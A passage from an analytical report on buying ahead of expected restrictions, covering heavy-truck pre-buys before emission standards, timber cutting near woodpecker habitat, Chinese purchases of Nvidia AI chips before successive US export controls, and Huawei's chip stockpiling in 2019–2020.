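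The close match may result partly from the method. The model gives each calendar year its own average, which forces the unexplained ups and downs within a year to cancel out. Because Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins dated the standard to July 2007, high sales in the first half of that year would automatically come with low sales in the second half.

Freeman and colleagues, of the consultancy ERM, tested a claim that emission standards destroy jobs because manufacturers hire workers for a surge in sales before a standard takes effect and then dismiss them. Three environmental groups commissioned the study. The study compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, which the new standard did not cover. In the six months before the standard took effect in January 2007, sales of heavy trucks were 38% higher than expected and production was 65% higher. In the next six months, neither differed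 significantly from the expected level. Employment did not change noticeably in either period. Freeman and colleagues concluded that something other than the standard had probably caused the surge, because sales should have dropped afterwards if buyers had purchased early.

Their estimates for Class 8 trucks alone are closer to those of Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins. Sales were 45% higher than expected over the 12 months before January 2007 and 23% lower over the 12 months after. Most of the slump came in the second half of 2007. Freeman and colleagues see the delay as a sign that the standard wasn't responsible. But they note that customers usually order trucks two to six months before delivery, and that trucks from the 2006 model year could still arrive in 2007. Late deliveries of trucks with old engines could therefore have hidden the start of the slump.

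Their other explanation is the recession that began around the start of 2008. Heavy truck sales have peaked and started to fall well before each US recession since the early 1970s, because companies put off large purchases when they expect bad times. The comparison with cars doesn't fully account for this, since most car buyers are individuals. The recession could explain much of the slump, but it doesn't explain why sales were so high in 2006. In *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the groups that commissioned the study, attributes the rise partly to investment that companies had delayed.

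Freeman and colleagues also reviewed four earlier studies of the 2007 standard:

| Study | Extra trucks before | Period before | Fewer trucks after | Period after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERA Economic Consulting, 2008 | 119,000 | 24 months | 183,000 | 24 months |
| Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins | 32,000 | 7 months | 36,000 | 7 months |
| Study for the Environmental Protection Agency, 2021 | None found | – | 15,400 | 6 months |
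| ACT Research, 2022 | 147,000 | 21 months | Not estimated | – |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. ACT Research included medium-sized trucks, for example, while the other figures cover only Class 8. NERA assumed that sales would have grown by 2% a year from 1995 without the standard, so it counted almost every effect of the business cycle as a response to the standard. The researchers also placed the deadline anywhere from January to July 2007, so some months fall in the surge in one study and in the slump in another. Buyers probably did bring purchases forward, since sales of the trucks most affected rose sharply before the deadline and fell after it, but how many trucks they bought early remains very uncertain.

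Researchers disagree even more about an earlier deadline. A court settlement had forced most engine makers to meet the 2004 emission standard by October 2002. *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation* (Lam and Bausell, 2007) found that heavy truck production in the United States and Canada rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before that date, but said only that early buying "might" be the cause. Freeman and colleagues found that US sales in the same months were 21% lower than they expected. Lam and Bausell compared truck production with earlier truck production, while Freeman and colleagues compared heavy truck sales with sales of cars and light trucks. If the truck market was recovering from a low point, production could have risen while sales still lagged behind those of cars.

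Freeman and colleagues found no surge in truck sales before the 2010 and 2014 standards. Sales were 24% below the expected level both before and after the 2010 deadline, which is unsurprising so soon after a deep recession. The 2014 standard reduced fuel use, which made new trucks cheaper to run and gave buyers less reason to avoid them.

The 2006 rush, whatever its size, had a minimal effect on emissions in 2022, according to *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards*, a 2025 working paper that compared the government's original forecasts with what had happened by then. The government made a larger error by assuming that owners would scrap their old trucks sooner than they did.

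### Timber and the red-cockaded woodpecker

Under the US Endangered Species Act, a landowner may not damage the habitat of a protected species that lives on the land. Before the animals arrive, the owner may remove whatever would attract them. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, usually more than 70 years old, and forages in pines that are at least about 30 years old. In the 1980s, an owner whose land had a colony could lose $30,000 to $200,000 in timber harvests.

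In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) studied 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina that government surveyors visited in 1984 and 1990. They used the number of known woodpecker colonies near each plot to measure how likely the restriction was. They compared plots with many and few colonies nearby, allowing for tree age and type, land quality and timber value.

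The owner of a 50-year-old stand of trees had an estimated 44.1% chance of cutting it over six years if there were no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171. Owners in areas with many woodpeckers also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think that a few owners probably changed their plans a lot while most didn't change theirs. For example, if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years.

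In total, owners cut an estimated 5,090 to 15,144 acres early, out of 961,000 acres of suitable private forest in the region. That is at most 1.6%, but the cutting was concentrated in the Sandhills, where most of the woodpeckers lived. The forest lost there could have housed 21 to 67 colonies under ideal conditions, compared with the 84 that lived on private land in the Sandhills in the early 1980s.

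The study has no before-and-after comparison, so landowners near woodpeckers could have differed from others in ways the data don't show. The surveyors' records also concealed each plot's owner and gave its location only to within about 1.4 miles. The effect was statistically significant when Lueck and Michael counted colonies within 10 or 15 miles but not within 5, possibly because the law already prevented cutting on some of the closest plots. In *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, Zhang (2004) also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber, and to clear all of it at once.

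Even so, the law may have helped the woodpecker overall, because it stopped owners who already had colonies from cutting their trees. Lueck and Michael could not estimate how much forest this saved.

After North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they normally did in a year. This figure comes from a 1999 newspaper report rather than a controlled study, but ordinary variation is unlikely to explain such a large jump.

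### How large the responses were and what predicted them

The extra harm was usually small compared with the harm the policy was meant to prevent. An increase of 1% or 2% in oil use for a few years is minor next to an 83% cut in American emissions, and the early truck purchases had almost no lasting effect. The main exception is the woodpecker habitat that owners destroyed. By the highest estimate, it could have supported nearly as many colonies as the law protected on private land in the Sandhills, and pines take decades to grow back.

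The truck rush was also short. According to Trucking Dive, research by the Environmental Protection Agency found early truck purchases only in the year before a rule, and for at most about eight months. Buying a truck long before a company needs it is expensive, as is holding a chip. Landowners avoided this cost because they could sell timber as soon as they cut it, and they kept responding to the threat for as long as it remained.

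People responded more when the restriction would cost them more. In 1992 the government drafted guidelines that halved the area of old forest an owner had to protect for each woodpecker colony, and from 1995 it exempted owners from further restrictions if they protected a fixed number of woodpeckers. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. The timing is consistent with the looser rules having reduced early cutting, although other things may also have changed between the two decades.

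The perceived probability of the restriction mattered too, as the buyer's formula implies. Oil prices followed the odds of the climate bill passing, and landowners cut more timber where more woodpeckers lived nearby. Truck buyers may also respond to how likely a rule seems. When the US government announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering its emission rules for 2027, *EPA's regulatory rollback would weaken 2027 pre-buy* (2025), an article in the trade publication Clean Trucking, predicted fewer early purchases.

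People also need to be able to act on what they expect. Coal plants that bought on the spot market responded to four years' notice, but those with long-term contracts barely did.

Export controls can stop people from buying a product altogether. None of these laws did that, so the truck buyers had less reason to stockpile than Chinese chip buyers do.

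## Chinese purchases of Nvidia chips before each round of US controls

In August 2022, the US government stopped sales to Chinese companies of the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's best AI chips. In October 2023 it also stopped sales of the A800 and H800, weaker versions that Nvidia had made for China, and in April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had weakened further. In January 2026, the Chinese government reportedly told some companies to stop ordering the H200, a much faster chip that the United States had just agreed to let them buy.

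Press reports, usually citing unnamed sources, describe what Chinese companies ordered, while Nvidia's accounts show roughly what it delivered. Orders can exceed deliveries by billions of dollars because new controls can block an order before the chips ship. Orders may also exceed what buyers want, since a company that expects a ban to free it from its contract risks little by ordering too much.

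| Restriction | Warning buyers had | Reported orders | Delivered before it applied | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and H100, August 2022 | None in public | No figure, but Nvidia expected up to $0.4 billion of sales that quarter | No figure | Firm on dates, thin on purchases |
| A800 and H800, October 2023 | Fears of a ban by August, then formal notice of 31 days, cut to 6 | $1 billion for 2023, and $4 billion to over $5 billion for 2024 | Orders for 2023 reportedly complete, probably few for 2024 | Unnamed sources for orders |
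| H20, April 2025 | Rumour only | About $12 billion | $4.6 billion from late January to 9 April, plus earlier sales | Unnamed sources for orders, Nvidia for deliveries |
| H200, January 2026 (by China) | Press reports that a decision was coming | No figure | None by late April | Unnamed sources for the pause, Nvidia for deliveries |

### How Nvidia counts its revenue from China

Nvidia used to assign revenue to countries by billing address. In its report for August to October 2025, it switched to the country where the customer has its headquarters, explaining that many customers handle their invoices in one central place, although the goods almost always go elsewhere. China accounted for $5.4 billion of revenue in August to October 2024 by billing address, according to the older accounts on CapEdge, a website that reproduces company filings. The new method raises that figure to $8.1 billion.

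The table below classifies sales by billing address for 2022 and 2023 and by headquarters from 2024, so the two groups of figures are not comparable. The earlier figures come from CapEdge. The later figures come from Nvidia's quarterly reports, except those for November to January, which are the annual totals in edgar.tools' *Segment Information* minus the other three quarters. Nvidia's quarters end late in the month.

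| Quarter | Counted by | Revenue from China ($ billion) | Change, China | Change, all other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Oct 2022* | Billing address | 1.1 | −38% | −15% |
| Aug–Oct 2023* | Billing address | 4.0 | +86% | +72% |
| Aug–Oct 2024* | Headquarters | 8.1 | +79% | +15% |
| Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | Headquarters | 7.8 | −4% | +17% |
| Feb–Apr 2025 | Headquarters | 9.7 | +24% | +9% |
| May–Jul 2025 | Headquarters | 4.0 | −59% | +24% |
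| Aug–Oct 2025 | Headquarters | 3.0 | −25% | +26% |
| Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | Headquarters | 3.1 | +3% | +20% |
| Feb–Apr 2026 | Headquarters | 4.6 | +49% | +18% |
| May–Jul 2026 | Headquarters | 7.9 | +73% | +15% |

*Compared with the average of the two quarters before. The other rows compare with the previous quarter.

If worldwide demand for AI alone drove sales, Nvidia's revenue from China should have changed about as much as its revenue from everywhere else. A larger rise in China just before a restriction is therefore evidence that buyers were anticipating it. This evidence is weak because the revenue figures include products that no control covered, such as many gaming graphics cards, and leave out demand that Nvidia didn't have enough chips to meet.

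### The ban of August 2022

Buyers had no chance to rush purchases before the 2022 ban. The US government told Nvidia on 26 August that it needed a licence, with immediate effect, to export the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia, according to the company statement in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. Nvidia disclosed the requirement on the evening of 31 August, five days after it took effect (Fortune, 2022).

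Nvidia said at the time that it could lose up to $400 million in sales. Converge Digest describes this figure as "potential sales" that Nvidia had included in its forecast of 24 August, two days before the government's letter, so it does not measure urgent Chinese orders.

The letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. About six weeks later, the US government issued its much broader October 2022 rule on chips and chipmaking. The letter was an early sign of that rule, but it gave buyers no time to stock up on A100s because the ban on them already applied.

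Some exports continued. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that the government let Nvidia make exports needed to support American A100 customers until 1 March 2023. Nvidia could also transfer technology to China to develop the H100, using its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023. Neither permission mentioned Chinese customers. TechPowerUp, relaying Chinese media, suggested that A100 shipments to China had continued until September, but gave no quantities.

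Revenue from China fell by 38% in the quarter of the ban, compared with 15% for the rest of Nvidia's customers. If it had fallen by only 15%, it would have been about $1.6 billion rather than $1.1 billion. Using unrounded figures, the difference is about $400 million, which matches Nvidia's warning almost exactly. The match may be partly coincidental, since sales of other products were also changing fast.

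### October 2023 and the notice that the government cut short

The 2022 controls applied only to chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with each other. To keep selling to China, Nvidia released the A800 in November 2022, which was an A100 with slower connections between chips. The H800 was a similar version of the H100. Chinese companies could buy both legally, but they knew that the US government could restrict these chips too at any time.

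By August 2023, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year at a cost of $1 billion, according to Malay Mail (2023), relaying a Financial Times report. They had also ordered $4 billion worth of Nvidia processors for 2024. Data Center Dynamics, citing the same report, wrote that Chinese companies wanted to stockpile A800s because they feared that the Biden administration was considering banning the chips, though it had not announced a rule.

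*Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* (Qian, 2023) reports the company's more ordinary explanation, that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months in advance. The size of the orders fits this account fairly well. Chinese customers paid Nvidia $4.3 billion for all kinds of products between February and July 2023, so $4 billion for the whole of 2024 was not extraordinary in a fast-growing market. But Nvidia had a reason to play down the idea that its customers were trying to buy chips before American controls took effect.

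Both explanations could be true. A company that would normally have ordered in December might have ordered in July because it feared a ban. Ordering early would also have given it an earlier place in the queue, which was valuable because Nvidia's chips were scarce everywhere.

The US government announced the ban on 17 October 2023. Nvidia (2023) told investors that day that the rule covered the A100, A800, H100 and H800, among other chips, and systems containing them. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, which left 31 days to ship finished products.

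This formal notice, unlike the earlier rumours, left the companies no time to get new chips made, so they searched for existing ones. Deng reports in *Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Nvidia's AI chips* that Xiamen Hongxin Electron-Tech, a circuit board maker moving into AI servers, told investors it was contacting several Nvidia distributors during the "limited window period". Hongxin did not deal directly with Nvidia and wouldn't say how far it had got. It had also ordered more than 9,000 chips from the Chinese start-up Enflame for a data centre, and said it would use more domestic chips if a complete ban came.

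Inspur, China's leading server maker, said it was "actively stocking up" because supplies were tight that year, but did not disclose how much it held. A shortage might lead a company to do this even without a ban. These statements show that companies were trying to get chips, but not how many they obtained.

*Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and others had ordered more than $5 billion worth of chips from Nvidia for 2024. Nvidia had already delivered its 2023 orders and was trying to ship some of the 2024 orders before mid-November 2023.

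On 23 October 2023, the US government told Nvidia that the controls applied immediately to some of its products. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023), the order covered chips that Nvidia had designed or marketed for data centres and that exceeded a performance threshold, including the A800 and H800. Buyers of these chips therefore had 6 days of formal notice instead of 31. The new rule also covered the RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card for games, but the earlier date did not apply to it because it was not sold for data centres.

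The change came too late to affect orders that companies had placed over the summer. The formal notice period lasted less than a week, but the total notice was at least 75 days, counting from the Financial Times report of 9 August. By cutting the notice short, the government mainly prevented Nvidia from making early deliveries of chips it had promised for 2024. It is unclear how many of those chips Nvidia managed to send.

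Chinese orders for Nvidia chips for 2024 may have grown from $4 billion in August to more than $5 billion in October. But the figures come from two press reports that name different groups of companies and rely on different sources, so the increase may not be real.

Nvidia's revenue from China nearly doubled in the quarter that ended on 29 October, compared with the average of the previous two quarters. Most of the increase came from the worldwide AI boom. Revenue from all other customers rose by 72%, and at that rate Chinese revenue would have been about $3.7 billion. It was $4.0 billion, so at most about $300 million appears to come from extra deliveries. Chinese companies would probably have taken more, but Nvidia couldn't make enough chips, so placing early orders was much easier than getting early deliveries.

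Nvidia's sales to China then fell sharply, from as much as a quarter of its data-centre revenue in the past to a "mid-single-digit percentage" in the three months from November 2023 to January 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. The fall is little evidence of earlier stockpiling, because a ban cuts sales whether or not buyers had stockpiled.

Nvidia lost less than the value of the cancelled orders. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was allocating its chips to customers in the United States and elsewhere, and expected no meaningful near-term effect. With other buyers waiting, Nvidia also had less reason to rush shipments to China.

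### The H20 and a control without a date

Nvidia then designed the H20, which was weak enough to be legal under the new rules. The US government had banned the A800 less than a year after its release, so Chinese buyers had good reason to think it might ban the H20 too.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had ordered $12 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, according to TechNode, citing Nikkei Asia. They had reportedly secured about a million chips, or about $12,000 per chip. All Chinese companies had spent $25.0 billion on Nvidia products in the previous financial year. The US government had announced no date for a control on the H20, so if the three companies were trying to buy ahead of one, they were acting on rumour and past experience.

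Nvidia (2025) reported that the US government told it on 9 April that exports of the H20 to China required a licence. According to TechNode, several billion dollars' worth of the chips the three companies had ordered had already reached China, but it was unclear whether the companies had received their full orders.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that it delivered only about 30%, by value, of the H20s it expected to sell in the six months from late January. It sold $4.6 billion worth by 9 April, and Morningstar's *Nvidia Earnings* reports that the control cost it another $2.5 billion in sales by the end of that quarter and $8.0 billion in the next. Without the control, it would therefore have sold about $15.1 billion worth over the six months, which makes the $12 billion figure for the three largest buyers plausible.

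At $12,000 each, $4.6 billion would buy about 380,000 chips. This is only a rough estimate of what Chinese companies received, because it excludes the H20s they bought in 2024 and some buyers may have paid a different price. Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock it no longer expected to sell and for supplies it had promised to buy. Many of the undelivered chips were evidently finished or already in production when the control took effect.

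Deliveries seem to have been speeding up. Nvidia sold about $63 million worth of H20s a day up to 9 April and had expected to sell about $139 million a day in the remaining 18 days of the quarter. Buyers might have been pressing for faster delivery, but factories might also have been producing more, or Nvidia might usually ship most towards the end of a quarter.

Advance payments are another possible sign of urgency, because they commit a buyer more than an order alone does. Customers worldwide paid Nvidia $6.2 billion in advance from February to April 2025. A year later, when total revenue was 85% higher but no H20s or H200s were going to China, they paid only $1.7 billion, according to Nvidia. The company doesn't say which customers paid, so the link to China is only a guess.

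### DeepSeek or fear of a ban

Chinese companies may have ordered chips in early 2025 to meet ordinary demand rather than to stockpile before the next US control. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones, and its sudden popularity gave cloud companies a reason to buy hardware to run it.

The timing only partly supports this explanation. Nvidia's revenue from China rose by 24% in February to April 2025, compared with 9% for other customers, even though H20 sales had to stop more than two weeks before the quarter ended. If revenue from China had also risen by 9%, it would have been about $1.1 billion lower. Adding the $2.5 billion of H20 sales lost because of the halt raises the gap to about $3.6 billion. DeepSeek's success and fear of a ban could each explain some of that gap.

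But the largest jump came earlier, in August to October 2024, when Nvidia's Chinese revenue was 79% above the average of the previous two quarters, while its revenue from other customers was only 15% higher. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 came too late to explain those purchases.

The release of the H20 could also explain that jump. Sales to China had collapsed after October 2023, and the H20 was a new product that Chinese companies could buy in place of the chips they had lost. They might have bought large numbers as soon as Nvidia could supply them, even without fearing another ban. Revenue from China then fell by 4% in the following quarter, while other customers bought 17% more. Steadily growing fear of a ban would not produce that pattern, although uneven deliveries could have hidden the effect of that fear.

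The surge is even harder to see under the older method, which counts revenue by billing address. By that measure, revenue from China was $5.4 billion in August to October 2024 and, according to Voronoi's *Nvidia Quarterly Revenue by Geographic Region (Q1 2015–Q1 2025)* (2025), $5.5 billion in February to April 2025. Counted by customers' headquarters, it rose by 19% between the same two quarters. Nvidia must therefore have billed Chinese companies at addresses outside China for much of the extra hardware.

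Records of what buyers did with the chips would best help show whether they were stockpiling. A company that bought H20s because of DeepSeek would have installed them at once, while one that was only building a reserve would have kept some in storage. The records could still mislead, because a company that feared a ban might also have installed its chips early rather than leave them idle.

Real demand and fear of a ban also reinforce each other. A company with more customers for its AI services loses more if its chip supply ends, so it has reason to stockpile more chips in response to the same rumour. Real demand probably explains most of the H20 orders, and fear of a ban probably made buyers place them sooner and perhaps order more. The evidence is too weak to say how much each contributed.

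The drop in sales afterwards is clearer. Nvidia's revenue from China fell by 59% in May to July 2025, while revenue from other customers rose by 24%. If revenue from China had grown at the same rate as the rest, it would have been about $12.0 billion rather than $4.0 billion. The $8.0 billion shortfall equals Nvidia's estimate of the H20 sales it lost that quarter. The Standard's *AI giant Nvidia beats earnings expectations but shares fall* put the actual drop in H20 sales from the previous quarter at $4 billion.

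In August 2025 the US government licensed some H20 exports again, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million from those licences. Earlier stockpiling may have reduced demand, but the licences covered only certain products and customers, so the weak sales are poor evidence that buyers had stockpiled.

### Beijing's pause on H200 orders

At the end of 2025 President Trump's administration reversed US policy and approved exports to China of the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20, on condition that the US government receive 25% of the revenue. The Chinese government had not yet decided whether to let the chips in.

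In January 2026 the Chinese government asked some technology companies to halt their H200 orders, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*, which relayed a report by The Information. The report said the government wanted to discourage companies from rushing to stockpile American chips before it reached a decision. The government was also expected to make companies buy domestic AI chips.

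The companies had reason to rush, because their own government might soon restrict the H200 and the US government might change its mind again. But large purchases would have weakened the policy the Chinese government was considering, because a company with a two-year supply of H200s has little need for domestic chips, whatever the rules require.

The Chinese government could act directly on the buyers, while American officials in 2023 could only stop the seller. A few large Chinese internet companies place most of the big orders, and Chinese officials can tell them to stop without publishing a rule or setting a date. The companies can hardly ignore such a request, because they depend on the same officials for permission to import and operate.

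The request came before any deliveries could start, because the US government was still processing the export licences. A rush in January could therefore have produced many orders but no chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the week of the request that Chinese demand for the H200 was strong and that the company would treat purchase orders as a sign of Chinese approval.

From February 2026, the US government licensed Nvidia to ship small amounts of H200s to specific Chinese customers. By late April the company had earned nothing from the licences and didn't know whether China would allow any imports. In the same months of 2025, it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in China.

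Deliveries began in the following quarter. In its accounts for May to July 2026, Nvidia reported that it had shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed and that the Chinese government had restricted the sales. These shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Nvidia had already taken a $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and supplies because demand had weakened.

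In August, Nvidia assumed in its forecast that it would sell no data-centre processors to China in the next quarter. It made the same assumption in November for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

An expected restriction therefore led to no visible rush in deliveries, partly because of the Chinese government's pause. The American licences also covered few chips, and each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection, which made it subject to a 25% tariff that Nvidia could not pass on to its customers. Even without the pause, Chinese companies could not have built up a large stock of H200s through legal purchases.

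Nvidia's total revenue from Chinese customers still rose, from $3.1 billion in the November–January quarter to $7.9 billion in the May–July 2026 quarter. Hardly any of that came from the H200. Between the last two quarters, Nvidia's revenue from China grew by $3.3 billion, while its worldwide sales of products for PCs, game consoles, cars and other uses outside data centres grew by only $0.8 billion. Even if all of that $0.8 billion had come from China, along with nearly $0.9 billion from H200s, about half of the $3.3 billion increase would remain unexplained.

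Much of the rest was probably data-centre equipment that Chinese companies bought for use abroad, or that Chinese server makers built into machines for foreign customers. Nvidia counts both as Chinese revenue, wherever the goods go. The first press report of the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres came a month after the quarter ended, so that report can't have caused the increase.

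## Stockpiling memory, chip dies and manufacturing equipment

A company that expects to lose access to finished AI chips can stockpile the dies, memory or machines it would need to make substitutes. Huawei stockpiled dies and processors in 2019 and 2020, Chinese buyers rushed to obtain high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2024, and Chinese chipmakers have bought equipment years before they needed it.

### Which inputs are worth storing

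Inputs often stay legal for longer than finished products. The US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but it had no country-wide control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until December 2024. Its rules had concentrated on logic chips, so Chinese firms could still buy HBM in massive volumes, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. This memory could be used in Chinese chips made to replace restricted ones such as the A100.

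How long an input stays useful depends on the product it goes into. Phone makers want a new processor almost every year, but telephone companies keep base stations, which connect phones to the network, for much longer. In Caixin's *Huawei Has a Sanction-Proof Pile of Processors, but They Won’t Last Long* (2020), the analyst Sheng Linghai said that stockpiling base-station chips made sense for this reason. Chips also keep well in storage. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* describes a processor that TSMC made for Huawei, packaged in the last week of August 2020 and used in a later laptop.

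HBM goes out of date as new generations appear, but a buyer facing a ban has to compare its stock with what it could get after the ban. According to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026), CXMT, China's leading memory maker, was producing HBM comparable to what South Korean companies first made in 2016. Samsung memory from 2024 would still compare well with CXMT's.

Chipmaking machines probably lose value most slowly. Patel and colleagues write that the NXT:1980, an older machine from the Dutch company ASML that prints circuit patterns with light, can still make fairly advanced chips. If holding a machine costs 20% of its price a year, rather than the 40% used earlier for AI chips, the formula for one buyer's decision gives a stock that would last 4.5 years, assuming a 60% chance of a ban and a substitute that costs 150% more.

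A buyer also has to keep its stocks of memory and dies in proportion. By Patel and colleagues' figures, 13 million stacks of HBM are enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, or about eight stacks each. Chipmaking machines need maintenance, often from the company that made them. Grunewald and Akula want the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing its machines in China, which would make the machines already there less useful. A buyer who expected this would also stockpile spare parts, or stockpile fewer machines.

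### Huawei's early start

Huawei began stockpiling chips well before the US government restricted it. In 2018 it had seen American sanctions hit ZTE, another Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. At the end of that year, just after Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, the company started storing American server processors and programmable chips. It eventually held enough for one and a half to two years, according to Thurrott's *Huawei’s Plan for the U.S. Blacklisting?*, citing Nikkei Asian Review.

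Huawei also bought memory. A vendor told Caixin that Huawei was ordering millions of units while the rest of the market was weak (*How Huawei Prepared for American Sanctions*, 2019). Suppliers had too much memory at the time, so a large order was less likely to push up the price. An executive at a company that assembled Huawei's devices said Huawei told his factory in February 2019 to store more American parts.

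In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, which bars exporters from sending American goods or technology to listed organisations without a licence. TSMC could still make chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei had about another year to order them.

Caixin reported that Huawei held chips and other components worth 167.4 billion yuan ($23.5 billion) at the end of 2019, 73.4% more than a year earlier, while its revenue had grown by only 19.1%. If the stock had grown at the same rate as revenue, it would have been worth about 115 billion yuan. The remaining 52 billion yuan, or roughly $7.4 billion, is a better measure of the stockpiling than the full $23.5 billion, because a company of Huawei's size needs large stocks anyway. Thurrott gives the full $23.5 billion as the amount Huawei spent on stockpiling.

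The clearest case is Huawei's Tiangang chip, the most important part of a 5G base station. TSMC began making more of them in late 2019. It eventually shipped more than 2 million, according to Bloomberg's sources in a report carried by TechCentral. The orders were so large that TSMC executives wondered at one point whether they had underestimated world demand. Outsiders who see only sales figures are unlikely to be able to tell stockpiling from ordinary growth if even the manufacturer couldn't.

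### The grace period of 2020

On 15 May 2020 BIS issued a rule that closed most of the gap that had let TSMC supply Huawei. In August it closed the rest by extending the rule to standard chips designed by other companies.

| Date | What changed | What Huawei could still get without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2019 | Huawei joined the Entity List | Many foreign-made chips, including its own designs from TSMC |
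| 15 May 2020 | The controls reached foreign-made chips that Huawei had designed | Its own designs already in production, until 14 September, and many standard chips |
| 17 August 2020 | The controls reached standard chips | Some remaining deliveries, until 14 September |

The savings clause of the May rule, in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), set different conditions for two groups of goods. Huawei's own products and designs that came directly from certain American technology or software could go ahead only if they were already on a dock for loading, aboard a vessel or other carrier, or on their way on 15 May, and only to fill an actual order. Goods that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs using American equipment, including Huawei's chips from TSMC, could still be shipped if production had started before 15 May and they left before midnight on 14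 September.

TSMC could supply these chips to Huawei without a licence only if it had started making them by the day of the announcement, and it then had four months to finish and ship them. An order that TSMC had accepted but not started was no use to Huawei without a licence, so the announcement couldn't set off a useful rush of new orders. Caixin described the condition more loosely, as covering orders placed before 15 May.

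Huawei reportedly placed one more large order with TSMC around that date. Gizchina's *Huawei places a $700 million order with TSMC to produce 5/7nm chips* (2020) reported it on 18 May, citing a Taiwanese newspaper. Chinascope's *Huawei Placed Emergency Order with TSMC* dates the order to 18 May, three days after the rule, and cites Japanese sources who said TSMC had refused it. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, later told investors that the company had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May, according to Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under US Sanctions* (2020). An order placed on 18 May would therefore have added nothing to Huawei's stock, while TSMC could have filled an earlier one only with chips it had already begun to make.

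Huawei could still order standard chips after 15 May. Yicai Global's *Who Will Take Huawei's USD8 Billion Chip Order?* reports, citing a chip maker, that Huawei had bought more from the Taiwanese designer MediaTek since May. BIS ended this option on 17 August, leaving Huawei less than a month to collect what it could. The law firm Covington's summary, *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to US Technology Abroad* (2020), explains that the new rule widened both categories of goods in the May rule.

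In the last weeks before the restrictions took effect, Huawei sometimes called suppliers at four in the morning, and some of them agreed to ship half-finished products or wafers that hadn't been tested or assembled, according to The Standard's *Huawei launches chip hunt as TSMC pulls plug*, citing Nikkei. Some dies on an untested wafer won't work, but Huawei was willing to take that risk and arrange the remaining steps itself because finished chips would have arrived too late.

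### How much Huawei bought at the end

The rush was large enough to show up in Taiwan's trade figures. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that exports in August 2020 rose 8.3% from a year earlier to a record $31.17 billion, and that the finance ministry put Huawei's contribution at $1.5 billion to $2 billion. That is about 5% or 6% of the month's exports.

The ministry's estimate seems plausible but may be a little high. The ministry compared exports with its own forecast, according to Caixin's *Taiwan Exports Surge to Record Amid Huawei Scramble for Chips* (2020), so the estimate depends on how good that forecast was. Economists also expected lower exports. Their median forecast was growth of 0.8%, which would have left exports about $2.2 billion lower. But the ministry also attributed the growth to people buying electronics to work and study at home, the usual increase in business in the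 second half of the year, and stabilised material prices.

Another comparison gives a lower figure of about $1.1 billion. Taiwan's exports to mainland China and Hong Kong rose by 22.9% in August, and its exports to the United States rose by 13.8%. Exports to China would have been about $1.1 billion lower if they had grown at the US rate. This assumes that the two markets would otherwise have grown equally fast, which is uncertain because Apple was preparing new phones. Exports rose again in September, by 9.4%, and the ministry again gave Huawei's stockpiling as one reason, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei’s stockpiling of chips drives up Taiwan exports for second consecutive month*.

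Sales at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design unit, rose by 49% in the first half of 2020, while Huawei's own revenue rose by only 13.1%. KrASIA's *HiSilicon’s rise as major chip supplier threatened by US sanctions* links the rise in HiSilicon's sales to stockpiling by Huawei.

### Whether full factories held Huawei back

Huawei did not get all the chips it wanted. In August 2020 Richard Yu, the head of its consumer business, said the company's phone production had "no chips and no supply", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Huawei says it’s running out of processing chips for smartphones* (2020). Yicai Global's source said Huawei had 8 million to 9 million of its best phone processors, but the company usually sold more than 10 million of its flagship phones.

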